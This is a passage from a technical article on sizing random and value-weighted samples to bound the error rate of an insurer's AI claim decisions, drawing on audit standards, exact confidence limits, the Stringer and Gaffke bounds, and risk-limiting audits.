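Evidence from real projects gives little reason to assume a low CR. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. Reviews that were started by AI agents or involved several of them tended to reach a decision faster but were no better in quality. This correlation does not show that AI reviewers catch nothing. Projects may have used them to replace human attention, in which case equal quality for less work would be a good result. But giving credit requires evidence that fewer errors remain,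 and faster decisions are not evidence of that.

### Does testing everything replace sampling?

Testing every transaction removes sampling risk, so auditors with software that can do this may seem not to need samples. One firm told the FRC in 2023 that it expected sampling to become a "last resort", for use where neither controls nor data analytics would do. An AI checker that reads all 100,000 decisions seems to let the insurer do without samples too.

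When software compares every payment with the policy limit, or every claim date with the period of cover, a human sample of the same comparisons would add almost nothing. But the records have to be right. If the database holds too high a limit for a policy, the software will approve overpayments up to that limit. The firms that were moving away from sampling told the FRC they would still use it to check whether the information companies gave them was reliable.

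A test that involves judgment, such as whether storm damage falls under an exclusion, is different. The checker reads all 100,000 decisions, corrects 585 and passes 390 wrong ones, but its log would look the same if those 390 had been correct. Testing every decision removes the sampling risk and leaves only the non-sampling risk, which here is the risk that the checker misjudges a decision. The insurer still needs people to review a sample, partly to estimate how many errors the checker missed, because it passed too many decisions for people to review them all.

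The FRC's AI guidance similarly says that a tool may report on a whole population but be less conclusive about each item than traditional testing would be. It adds that it may be impossible to compare the two kinds of evidence quantitatively. That would make a specific CR, such as 0.4, hard to justify. The guidance allows less human review when a tool has tested consistently well and staff know how to use it. It says firms should test a tool for each use, including unusual cases and known weaknesses, and suggests testing again when an update materially changes its performance.

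Auditors may soon be allowed to rely more on controls. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is taking comments on its three August drafts until December 15 (*Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026). Auditors now have to test the figures directly for every material type of transaction, however low the risk. The drafts would remove that requirement. They would also let auditors respond to some risks by testing controls alone, according to the summary in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB. Auditors could do this only if the inherent risk is not near the top of the scale and the controls reduce the remaining risk to an acceptably low level.

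In the audit risk model, this is the case where CR is so low that the required sample falls to zero. The insurer would not qualify, because it set IR at 1. If it had good evidence for an IR of 0.25, it would need a CR of 0.2 or less. *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), from New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, lists the work of documenting such a conclusion among the likely costs. That work seems worthwhile, because the auditors in the FRC's review seldom explained their reliance on other evidence.

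The drafts are stricter about the evidence itself. Auditors now only have to consider whether information is reliable. Under the drafts, they would have to *evaluate* its reliability and support that evaluation by testing the controls over the information or by other procedures. The IAASB also asks for views on its guidance about whether automated controls still operate consistently under new technologies. Auditors have traditionally needed few tests of an automated control because ordinary software treats the same input the same way every time. A language model may treat the same input differently from one run to the next, and its supplier may change it without the insurer noticing.

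These standards are still drafts. The IAASB aims to issue the final versions in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). The drafts propose a gap of about 18 months before the standards apply, which suggests they would first cover accounting periods beginning around the middle of 2029.

For now, the insurer can compare the staff time the credit saves with the staff time needed to justify it. A CR of 0.4 saves 98 reviews a month. If a proper test of the checker takes as much staff time as 200 reviews, the credit makes up that time in just over two months, provided neither AI changes in the meantime. If one of them changes every quarter, the saving is small, and the insurer might as well set CR at 1 and do the 320 reviews. The checker would still be worth running, since in this example it corrects 585 errors a month, about 100 times as many as staff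 would find in 1,500 random reviews.

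## Sizing a random sample to bound the error rate

If the insurer doesn't rely on its checker, all its evidence about the month's errors must come from a random sample of decisions. The simplest method is to count the wrong decisions in the sample and ignore the size of each error. Auditors call this attribute sampling and use it mainly to test controls. It can show, for example, that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong. The number of reviews needed depends on that limit, the confidence level and how many errors the insurer expects to find.

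### Defining the population

The insurer first needs a complete list of the month's decisions, because a sample provides no evidence about outputs that had no chance of selection. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British standard on audit sampling, has auditors obtain evidence that their list is complete. A log of AI decisions may omit claims on which the system crashed or gave no answer, so the insurer should compare the log with its list of claims received.

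It also needs a fixed unit and a written definition of error. The standard's example is an auditor who asks customers what they owe. If a customer's answer differs from the company's records only because a payment already sent arrived a few days later, the difference is not an error. A payment credited to the wrong customer leaves the total unchanged, so it may not count in this test either, though it could matter elsewhere in the audit. The insurer should settle similar cases, such as a letter that refuses a claim correctly but cites the wrong clause, before the review starts, because one reclassified decision can change the result. The insurer's working limit is 0.75%, or 750 errors of average size in 100,000 decisions. Six errors in 1,500 reviews give an upper error limit of 0.79%, which is over the working limit, but five give 0.70%, which is under it.

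Reviewers will be unable to check some decisions, perhaps because a document is missing. Auditors must count such an item as an error if they have no other way to test it. They may replace an item only when the test doesn't apply to it, as with a properly voided check. The insurer could replace a claim that the customer withdrew, but not one whose file was lost.

A new model or an edited prompt normally starts a new population. Auditors face a similar question when a company has several offices, and GAO lets them treat the offices as one population if the controls are parts of a single system. The auditor considers how uniform the controls are, whether an office can change them significantly, and whether anyone needs a separate conclusion for each office. By these tests, a second model is a separate population, but a prompt with a corrected typo probably isn't. It is hard to predict which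 edits matter, so the insurer should record the model and prompt version with every decision. If the insurer changes the prompt every week and wants a separate bound of 1% for each version, it needs about 1,200 reviews a month instead of 299.

### Random and haphazard selection

The calculations below work only if the insurer knows each decision's chance of selection. In the simplest design, every decision has the same chance. A computer can draw such a sample from a list in seconds. Auditors also use *haphazard* selection, in which a person picks items without a system but tries to avoid bias. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the same standard, says haphazard selection is "not appropriate when using statistical sampling".

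Auditors confuse random and haphazard selection in practice. In its study of seven firms, the FRC found several audit files in which the sample-size calculator recorded the selection as "Random" although the team had used "Haphazard". In some cases this led to potentially inaccurate error projections and too little thought about bias. Several teams also gave no reason for choosing haphazard selection when they could plausibly have drawn a random sample. All seven firms agreed to consider changing their guidance to make random selection the clearly preferred method.

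Suppose 10% of the insurer's claims have long files, and these claims account for half of the 390 wrong decisions. If a reviewer picks claims by scrolling through the list, and is half as likely to pick any given long file as any given short one, the error rate in the sample will average 0.31% instead of the true 0.39%. Picking more claims this way makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

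Taking every 67th decision from a random starting point would also give about 1,500 reviews, and auditors accept this method if the list has no pattern that matches the interval. Reviewing all of one Tuesday's decisions is much worse, because neighbouring decisions tend to be similar. IAASA says such blocks are rarely suitable for drawing conclusions about a whole population.

### How many reviews without an error

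If a fraction *p* of decisions are wrong, a randomly chosen decision is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, 100 reviews would find no errors 37% of the time, so a clean sample of 100 is weak evidence that the rate is lower. For 95% confidence, the insurer needs a sample large enough that a rate of 1% would produce no errors at most 5% of the time. With *C* for the confidence level, this means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*:

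$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For *p* = 1%, *n* is 298.1, which rounds up to 299. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*. This gives the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, after *n* reviews without an error.

| Error rate to rule out | Reviews needed, all without error | Time at 1,500 reviews a month |
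|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 6 days |
| 0.5% | 598 | 12 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 20 months |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 166 years |

Lowering the limit on the error rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many reviews. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes far fewer extra reviews, increasing the sample only from 299 to 459 at a limit of 1%. For a limit of one in a million, the sample would be larger than the number of decisions the AI makes in two years.

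Medical researchers use the same calculation. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, solve it for the limit instead of the sample size, which gives 1 − (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*). In their example, a cancer drug causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients, and doctors test an additional treatment that might prevent it. If seven patients receive it and none lose their hearing, the doctors can say with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%. That may justify a larger trial, but Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such a small sample that a treatment is harmless.

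An upper limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety evidence, companies use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that were not seen in trials and appear only after a drug goes on sale. This can make those side effects look more common than they are.

Small samples in which no errors are found are common in AI research too. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, used a second model to check 40 of its judgments, and the second model agreed with all of them. The paper points out that the 95% upper limit on disagreement is still about 7%, far too high to support a claim about an error rate near 0.5%. That claim would need 598 checks with no disagreements. The sample also included none of the scorer's rejections, so the 7% limit does not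 apply to those.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure of 2,995 clean audits to bound the error rate at 0.1%. The paper adds that the bound no longer holds if reviewers use the results to decide when to stop.

### The limit when reviewers find errors

With *x* errors in *n* reviews, the upper limit is the value of *p* that leaves only a 5% chance of *x* errors or fewer:

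$$\sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson or exact limit. When the sample has no errors, the sum has a single term, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the equation reduces to the one above. If it has errors, a spreadsheet can solve the equation.

The formula in most introductory textbooks adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed error rate, which works badly when errors are rare. If a sample contains no errors, the formula gives an upper limit of zero. For six errors in 1,500 outputs, it gives 0.67%, while the exact limit is 0.79%. If the true rate were 0.67%, a sample of that size would have six errors or fewer about 13% of the time, so the textbook limit provides much less than 95% confidence. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical research that recommends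 exact limits for this reason.

The sample also gives an exact lower limit, but it is seldom useful when errors are rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied exact limits to sampled model outputs to bound the chance of a harmful one. When the sample contained no harmful output, the lower limit was zero. The paper notes that getting above zero can take an exceedingly large sample when harm is rare. A sample with no errors is therefore consistent with any error rate from zero to the upper limit.

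### Why the size of the population hardly matters

A million decisions need a sample of about the same size as 100,000 do. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, a randomly chosen one has a 1% chance of being wrong in either case, and removing it from the list barely changes the chance for the next one. The size of the population matters only when the sample is a noticeable part of it.

For a population of *N* decisions with *D* errors, the exact chance that *n* different decisions are all right is

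$$\frac{\binom{N-D}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The insurer can use this to find the smallest clean sample that rules out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence:

| Decisions in the population | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 500 | 225 |
| 1,000 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 298 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 |

A common shortcut, the *finite-population correction*, multiplies the margin of error by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)). For 1,500 reviews out of 100,000, this factor is 0.992, so the insurer can ignore the correction. GAO says the effect is generally small unless the sample exceeds 10% of the population.

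*TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that runs AI models, excluded many records as irrelevant and used the exact version to show that at least 95% of those exclusions were correct. Human reviewers checked a random 600 and found four mistakes, which put the lower limit on the share of correct exclusions at 98.53%. Treating the population as infinite would have lowered that limit only to 98.48%, still well above the target.

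Population size does matter if the limit is a number of errors or an amount of money. The insurer tolerates 750 average-sized errors a month. In 100,000 decisions, that is a rate of 0.75%, and ruling it out takes 398 reviews with no errors. If the AI decided a million claims and the limit stayed at 750 errors, the rate would be 0.075%, and the sample would have to be about ten times as large. IAASA likewise says that, in sampling by value, a larger total needs a larger sample unless materiality rises in proportion.

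### False alarms

A sample can give false assurance, by suggesting that the error rate is acceptable when it isn't, or cause a false alarm, by suggesting that an acceptable rate is too high. According to the FRC's standard, auditors worry mainly about false assurance because it can lead to a wrong opinion, while a false alarm usually just means extra work. The 95% confidence level limits only the risk of false assurance.

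The 299-review plan causes many false alarms because a single error in the sample counts as a failure. The insurer's true error rate is 0.39%, well under 1%, but a random sample of 299 decisions will contain no errors only 31% of the time. The AI would therefore fail the review in about two months out of three, and the insurer might delay payments or withdraw an AI that was working acceptably.

Allowing some errors reduces the problem but takes a larger sample. Every plan in this table has at most a 5% chance of passing a month with a true error rate of 1%.

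| Errors allowed | Reviews needed | Chance of passing at the true rate of 0.39% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 31% |
| 1 | 473 | 45% |
| 2 | 628 | 56% |
| 4 | 913 | 71% |
| 6 | 1,182 | 82% |
| 8 | 1,441 | 88% |

So a reliable test against a limit of 1% takes nearly all of the insurer's 1,500 reviews, about five times the usual minimum of 299. The minimum is a sensible choice only when the firm expects almost no errors. At a true error rate of 0.01%, the outputs would pass the 299-review test 97% of the time.

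The closer the true error rate is to the limit, the more reviews the insurer needs. Its working limit is 0.75% if errors are of average size. With 1,500 reviews, it can allow five errors, and a month with a true rate of 0.39% would pass only 47% of the time. To pass about four such months in five, the insurer would need around 2,750 reviews and could allow 13 errors. That is nearly twice as many reviews as its staff can do, so it has to hire reviewers, accept frequent false alarms or find a more efficient way to sample.

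Planning also requires a guess at the error rate. The standard lets auditors base it on their knowledge of the controls or on a small preliminary sample. A preliminary sample helps little when errors are rare, since a sample of 100 of the insurer's decisions would contain no errors 68% of the time. Last month's 1,500 reviews are a better guide if the model and prompt have not changed.

A sample can fail the test even when the error rate is below the limit. One error in 299 reviews is consistent with any rate from about 0.02% to 1.6%, using 95% confidence at each end. GAO advises against enlarging a failed sample unless the auditor planned for that in advance.

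### Why common audit sample sizes are too small

Auditors usually test controls with much smaller samples than any of these plans require. To show with 90% confidence that a control fails no more than 5% of the time, GAO generally tests 45 items and allows no failures, or tests 78 and allows one, or 158 and allows four. To test compliance with laws when controls are weak, it uses 58 items at 95% confidence. Some firms in the FRC's study allow one failure if auditors test 40 items instead of 25. Testing 25 items without a failure bounds the failure rate at only about 9%.

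If the insurer's AI made ten times as many wrong decisions, or 3,900 a month, a random sample of 25 decisions would still contain no errors 37% of the time. A sample of 45 would contain none 17% of the time.

GAO accepts 90% confidence because auditors also learn about controls from other tests, interviews and observation. A failed control also doesn't always cause an error, since an invoice that nobody approved may still be correct. These reasons usually don't apply to an AI team that borrows the sample size of 25, because it is counting actual errors, often with no other evidence about them. A 9% error rate would also be far too high for most uses.

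### Finding a failure in AI research

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* applies the zero-error formula to people's understanding of AI-written work. Under its proposal, independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a lab trains its models, and question the staff responsible, who would have to explain it without AI help. If the staff could not, the lab would have to pause any release that depended on the work.

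The paper calculates how many audits it takes to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The paper suggests that 17 audits a quarter would be a modest budget. If 25% of the work were poorly understood, that many audits would almost certainly find some of it. But if 5% were, they would find no such work 42% of the time, and even if all 17 audits passed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 16%. The paper acknowledges that at lower failure rates auditors would have to rely on signs of trouble, such as falling review activity. Audits chosen because of such signs can't bound the failure rate.

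Under the proposal, auditors report the results of randomly selected audits separately from the rest. They may normally drop an audit while preparing for it if they see good evidence of understanding, but they must carry out any audit selected at random. Otherwise, they could cancel the audits that looked likely to pass and make the failure rate seem too high.

The unit is harder to define here than in an insurer's claims log. A "contribution" might be a single experiment or the combined work of hundreds of AI agents, and the auditors would need a list of contributions before they could sample at random. If the list is short, they need fewer audits. With 40 contributions in a quarter, ten of which would fail an audit, 13 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

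The table also assumes that failures are independent. Auditors who draw at random from a complete list can describe that quarter's work without this assumption, because their selection doesn't depend on where the failures are. Predicting the next quarter from a formula like this does require the assumption, which would be wrong if several failures had a common cause. Mandap and colleagues raise the same concern about documents that share an author or a prompt. It is also unknown how often auditors would recognise a lack of understanding, because no lab has yet tried comprehension audits.

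### Checking part of a long document

A reviewer may also sample within one output, by checking a few of the statements in a long report and approving the whole if they are right. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much such an approval is worth. They consider a document with *n* claims, of which a reviewer checks *b* at random. A reliable document contains no false claims, and an unreliable one contains *f*. An unreliable document passes if the reviewer happens to miss every false claim, which has probability

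$$q = \frac{\binom{n-f}{b}}{\binom{n}{b}}$$

This is the formula for a finite population again. Bańka and Chudziak then use Bayes' rule to get the probability that a document is reliable *given* that it passed, which they call the Predictive Value of Pass (PVP). If a share *r* of documents is reliable to begin with,

$$PVP = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)q}$$

The formula requires a figure for *r*, and Bańka and Chudziak assume 50%.

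To test the formula, they assembled documents from two public collections of claims that people had already labeled as supported or not. For each combination of settings, they made 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable documents and simulated 20 reviews of each. The documents had between 10 and 80 claims, and each review checked three, five or ten claims. With two false claims and five checks, 22% of unreliable documents passed when they had 10 claims, and 88% passed when they had 80. The PVP fell from 82% to 53%, barely above the 50% of documents that were reliable to begin with. To keep the PVP at 80%, a reviewer has to check five claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80.

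This result is consistent with the rule that population size hardly matters, because the number of false claims stayed at two, so the error rate fell from 20% to 2.5% as the documents grew. When Bańka and Chudziak instead kept the rate at 20%, the PVP fell only from 82% to 76%. A fixed number of checks will therefore do for documents of any length if readers can tolerate a small share of errors, but the number has to grow with length if one false claim can make a document unacceptable, as a wrong drug dose might.

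The result also depends on the assumption that 50% of documents are reliable before checking. If 90% are, checking five of a document's 80 claims and finding all five correct raises the probability that it is reliable only from 90% to 91%. Bańka and Chudziak would accept a document when the PVP is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*), where *V* is the benefit of accepting a reliable document and *L* is the loss from accepting an unreliable one. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%, so the document was acceptable before anyone checked it. If the loss is 19 times the benefit, the threshold is 95%, and five checks are not enough.

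The experiments provide little evidence about real reviews. The simulated reviewer never made a mistake and chose claims at random, so the results could hardly have differed from the formula. All false claims counted equally, and no AI wrote the documents. A real reviewer also doesn't know how many false claims an unreliable document contains, and that number greatly affects how many unreliable documents pass review. With five false claims out of 80 instead of two, a reviewer who checked five claims would pass 72% of unreliable documents instead of 88%.

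## Sampling by value when some errors cost more

In a random sample of decisions, a wrong $40 claim and a wrong $40,000 claim each count as one error. Auditors who want a limit on error in dollars often weight the selection by value. In *monetary unit sampling*, the sampling unit is a single dollar, and reviewers check the claim that each selected dollar belongs to. A $20,000 claim is therefore 50 times as likely to be selected as a $400 claim.

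Sampling by value matters most when the errors are in large claims. If 25 of the insurer's 500 largest decisions were completely wrong, those errors alone would reach its materiality threshold. A random sample of 398 decisions, enough to rule out an error rate of 0.75%, would include at least one of those 25 only 9% of the time. Selecting decisions by randomly sampling 400 individual dollars would include at least one 98% of the time.

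### Selecting dollars and projecting errors

The insurer lists its claims with the amount claimed and a running total. It then divides the total value by the number of selections it wants to get the *sampling interval*. For 400 selections from $50 million, the interval is $125,000. Next it picks a random starting point within the first interval, say the 80,000th dollar. Its reviewers check the claim that contains that dollar, then the claims that contain the 205,000th, the 330,000th and so on. A $400 claim has a 0.32% chance of selection, a $20,000 claim has a 16% chance, and a claim of $125,000 or more is certain to be selected.

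For each wrong claim, the reviewers calculate the *taint*, which is the error divided by the claim's value. Each selected dollar represents one interval, so the projected error is the taint multiplied by the interval. In an example from GAO, the interval is $300,000 and the auditor finds two errors. One is a $100 error in a $1,000 item, so the taint is 10% and the projected error is $30,000. The other is a $50,000 error in a $500,000 item. That item is larger than the interval, so the auditor was certain to select it, and its error is counted as $50,000 without projection. The total is $80,000.

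GAO generally uses monetary unit sampling when auditors know the value of each item, are mainly looking for overstatement and expect little error in total. An item's error also must not exceed its value. As a rule of thumb, GAO's auditors choose this method if they expect errors in at most 10% of the sampling units, and a different one above 30%. The insurer's error rate of 0.39% is well within the range where monetary unit sampling needs the smallest sample.

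### Where the factor of 3 comes from

Let *V* be the total value and *T* the tolerable error, here the insurer's working limit. If *T* dollars are wrong, a randomly chosen dollar is wrong with probability *T*/*V*. The chance that *n* random dollars include no wrong one is

$$\left(1-\frac{T}{V}\right)^n \approx e^{-nT/V}$$

For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so *nT*/*V* has to be about 3.0, as in the rule of three. This gives

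$$n = \frac{3.0 \times V}{T}$$

The formula assumes that wrong claims are wrong for their full value, which is the hardest case to detect. If each wrong claim were only 25% wrong, the same *T* dollars of error would come from claims worth 4*T* dollars, and a sample would be more likely to include one of them.

The formula gives sample sizes close to those that audit firms use. For the FRC's test balance of £31.5 million, with performance materiality of £1.2 million, it gives 31.5 × 3.0 / 1.2 = 78.75, or 79 items. The seven firms' calculators gave between 71 and 79. By the same formula, 71 items provide about 93% confidence, which is within the 90–95% that the firms want for a significant risk. This agreement is not very surprising, because most of the firms started from the same sampling guide, published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Five of the seven let the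 audit team choose the selection method. One prefers monetary unit sampling because teams can apply it more consistently.

For the insurer, the formula gives 50,000,000 × 3.0 / 375,000 = 400 reviews, almost the same as the 398 decisions chosen at random. But if the reviewers find no errors, the 400 reviews support a dollar limit whatever the size of any errors in the unreviewed decisions.

### Reviewing the largest claims in full

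The insurer could instead treat its 500 largest claims as key items, review all of them and sample only the other $40 million in claims. The sample then needs 40,000,000 × 3.0 / 375,000 = 320 reviews, for a total of 820. Reviewing the 500 key items reduces the sample by only 80 reviews, so it is an inefficient way to measure the error.

It makes more sense as a way of correcting errors. If large claims go wrong as often as the others, reviewing a $20,000 claim corrects $78 of error on average (0.39% of $20,000), while reviewing a $400 claim corrects $1.56. Corrected errors also no longer count toward the insurer's limit. The table compares ways of using all 1,500 reviews, assuming that 0.39% of the money in each group is wrong and that every wrong claim is wrong for its full value.

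| Use of 1,500 reviews | Chance that the month passes |
|---|---|
| Sample all $50 million | 47% |
| Review the 500 largest claims, sample the rest, leave the errors in large claims uncorrected | 45% |
| Review the 500 largest claims, sample the rest, correct the errors in large claims | 65% |

Without the corrections, the key items gain the insurer nothing.

Auditors need to justify the threshold for a key item, and often don't. In several audits, the FRC found that the team hadn't adequately explained why it picked particular items. When a team did give a reason, it was usually size, such as "selecting everything over 50% of performance materiality", with little or no justification for the 50%. Two firms' guidance also focused almost entirely on size rather than other signs of risk.

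The arithmetic supports the complaint, because at 95% confidence the interval is a third of performance materiality, so monetary unit sampling already selects every item above 33% of it. Adding a threshold of 50% to this method selects no further items. For the insurer, 50% would be $187,500, which may be more than any of its claims. Its $10,000 threshold is easier to justify if a review costs about $40 of staff time. With an estimated error rate of 0.4%, reviewing a $10,000 claim corrects $40 of error on average, so only claims above $10,000 are worth reviewing. If some kinds of claim, such as those with long files, go wrong more often, their threshold should be lower.

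### What one partial error does to the limit

Suppose the insurer reviews the 320 sampled claims and finds one error, a $400 claim that the AI overpaid by $100. The taint is 25%, so the projected error is 0.25 × $125,000 = $31,250. This is the best estimate of the total error, but the insurer needs the upper error limit.

Auditors commonly calculate it with the *Stringer bound*. Stringer developed it for his audit firm with Frederick Stephan of Princeton, partly because the usual statistical formulas gave no sensible answer for a sample without errors. The bound starts from the limits for complete errors. With 95% confidence, a sample with no errors is consistent with up to 3.00 expected errors, a sample with one error with up to 4.74, and a sample with two with up to 6.30. Call these numbers *F*₀, *F*₁ and *F*₂. The auditor sorts the taints from largest to smallest, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on,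 and calculates

$$\text{upper limit} = I\left[F_0 + (F_1-F_0)\,t_1 + (F_2-F_1)\,t_2 + \dots\right]$$

where *I* is the interval. For one error with a taint of 25%, this is $125,000 × (3.00 + 1.75 × 0.25), or about $430,000.

| Errors in 320 reviews | Projected error | Upper limit (nearest $5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $375,000 |
| One, taint 25% | $31,250 | $430,000 |
| One, taint 100% | $125,000 | $595,000 |
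| Two, taints 100% and 25% | $156,250 | $640,000 |

A single $100 mistake raises the limit from $375,000 to about $430,000, which puts the month over its working limit. The new figure is still below materiality of $500,000, but the insurer needs that margin for errors that reviewers miss and should not use it for sampling risk.

The insurer could have planned for one such error, which would have required 367 reviews instead of 320. Allowing for one complete error would have required 507. The minimum sample is a bad plan here for the same reason as in attribute sampling. If 0.39% of the $40 million is wrong, and every error is for the full value, 320 reviews have only a 29% chance of containing no errors.

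### What statisticians have proved about the Stringer bound

Auditors relied on the Stringer bound for decades without a proof that it holds at the stated confidence. Pap and van Zuijlen (1996), in *On the asymptotic behaviour of the Stringer bound*, reported that there was no rigorous proof and no known counterexample, although the bound was rather conservative in practice. De Jager, Pap and van Zuijlen (1997), in *Facts, phantasies, and a new proposal concerning the stringer bound*, wrote that no counterexamples had been available until 1994.

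When every error is complete, the bound reduces to the ordinary limit on a count of errors, which is valid. Partial errors are the difficult case. A later paper by Pap and van Zuijlen shows that, in large samples, the bound is conservative at confidence levels above 50% but too low at levels below 50%. This supports using it at 95%, though a large-sample result doesn't prove that the bound is valid for a sample of 320. The bound may be too low for low-risk work, where the firms in the FRC's study generally require only 33–50% confidence.

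In practice, the Stringer bound tends to be too high at 95% confidence. *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* (Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, 2020) calls it too conservative and proposes an alternative based on a different statistical method, empirical likelihood. Suppose the insurer's true error is $375,000, every error has a taint of 25%, and the insurer reviews 1,000 of the smaller claims. The Stringer bound would then fall below the true figure less than one time in 1,000, although 95% confidence allows one in 20. This unneeded caution leads to false alarms, and it arises because the calculation assumes a taint of 100% for errors not found in the sample.

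A newer upper limit, based on a test Gaffke proposed in 2005, applies to the average of any numbers between 0 and 1, such as taints. Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 that it is valid. To calculate the limit, the insurer adds an imaginary claim with a taint of 100% to its 320 real ones. It gives the 321 taints random weights that sum to one and takes the weighted average, then repeats both steps many times with new weights. The upper limit is the value that only 5% of these averages exceed.

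For one error with a taint of 25%, Gaffke's limit is about $410,000, compared with $430,000 from Stringer, so the month still fails, but by less. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, show that a slightly tighter limit is possible, but in their simulations Gaffke's interval was always the shortest of those they compared. For complete errors, Gaffke's method gives the same limits as the exact method for counts. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, provides free software that calculates Gaffke's limit in less than a millisecond.

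The proof requires independent draws, and according to *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026), the limit may not apply to the overall average if the draws have different expected values. Taking every 125,000th dollar from one random start breaks both conditions, because the start determines every selection and each selection comes from its own stretch of the list. The insurer can avoid the problem by having a computer draw each dollar separately from the whole $40 million.

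### Claims recorded at zero

An item with no recorded value contains no dollars, so monetary unit sampling can never select it. If the insurer sampled from the amounts its AI *paid*, a refused claim would have a value of zero. The AI could wrongly refuse every claim for a certain illness, and no sample of any size would include one. Claims that the AI underpaid would be selected too rarely. A valid $5,000 claim on which it paid $50 would have a hundredth of the chance of selection it should have. The $4,950 error would also be 99 times the recorded value, a taint of 9,900%, and neither the Stringer bound nor Gaffke's allows a taint above 100%.

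Auditors have the same difficulty with debts that a company has left out of its accounts. GAO's solution is to sample from a related list in which the missing items appear. For example, to look for bills unrecorded at the end of the year, an auditor samples later payments and checks whether each one should have been in the accounts. If a $10,000 payment should have been there and wasn't, the taint is 100%.

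The amount *claimed*, which is already the insurer's benchmark for materiality, gives it such a list. A $5,000 claim has the same chance of selection whether the AI paid or refused it, and a wrong refusal has a taint of 100%. An error can still exceed the amount claimed if the AI pays $4,000 on a $400 claim, but ordinary software can block any payment larger than the claim. Small claims are still unlikely to be selected (the chance is 0.07% for a $90 claim with an interval of $125,000), so a sample by value is a poor test of whether the insurer treats customers with small claims lawfully. A separate random sample of refusals would test that better.

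Sampling by value does not work if the items have no dollar values. In that case, GAO has auditors estimate the sample size from the total, generally increase it by at least 25% because random selection is less efficient, and draw the items at random.

### Why reviewers can't simply continue

If the insurer finds one error in 320 reviews and then reviews more claims to try to lower the limit, it weakens the guarantee that the methods so far provide. Suppose it uses three of the plans for ruling out an error rate of 1% one after another. It starts with 299 reviews and accepts the month if they contain no errors. Otherwise, it extends the sample to 473 and allows one error, and if that fails too, it extends to 628 and allows two. Each plan alone would pass a month with a true rate of 1% at most 5% of the time, but together they pass it 9% of the time. Further extensions would raise this figure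 again.

A *confidence sequence* solves the problem by giving a new interval after every review, with the guarantee that *all* the intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time. The reviewers can look at the results whenever they like and stop for any reason, because the guarantee still holds for the interval they stop at.

The idea came to accounting from elections. In a *risk-limiting audit*, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced, officials compare randomly drawn paper ballots with the announced result. They stop once the evidence for the result is strong enough, and otherwise count all the ballots. The "risk limit" is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong result. Statisticians later used confidence sequences to decide when such audits could stop.

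In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) adapted risk-limiting election audits to financial accounts. Transactions matter in proportion to their value, whereas ballots all count equally. Their audit also estimates the fraction of the total value that is misstated, rather than testing an announced result. They define a *risk-limiting financial audit* as a procedure that produces an interval no wider than ε that contains the true fraction with probability at least 1 − δ. The auditor chooses ε and δ, for example 5% for each.

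Certainty would require far more review. An auditor who accepts no risk of a wrong answer has to review items from the largest down until the unreviewed ones total less than the tolerable error. The insurer would have to review nearly all its 100,000 claims.

### Betting against an error total

Shekhar and colleagues build their intervals from imaginary bets. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each review, bets that the fraction of the money in error is not some candidate value *m*, such as 0.94% ($375,000 out of $40 million). The odds make the bets fair if *m* is correct. In a fair game, a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of *ever* turning $1 into $20, a result known as Ville's inequality. So if the gambler reaches $20, the auditor rejects *m*. The interval consists of every candidate not yet rejected.

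In symbols, let π(*i*) be claim *i*'s share of the total value and *f*(*i*) its taint. The true wrong fraction *m*\* is the sum of π(*i*)*f*(*i*) over all claims. At step *t* the auditor draws a claim *I*ₜ that nobody has reviewed yet, with probability *q*ₜ(*I*ₜ), and calculates

$$Z_t = f(I_t)\,\frac{\pi(I_t)}{q_t(I_t)}, \qquad \mu_t(m) = m - \sum_{j<t} \pi(I_j)\,f(I_j)$$

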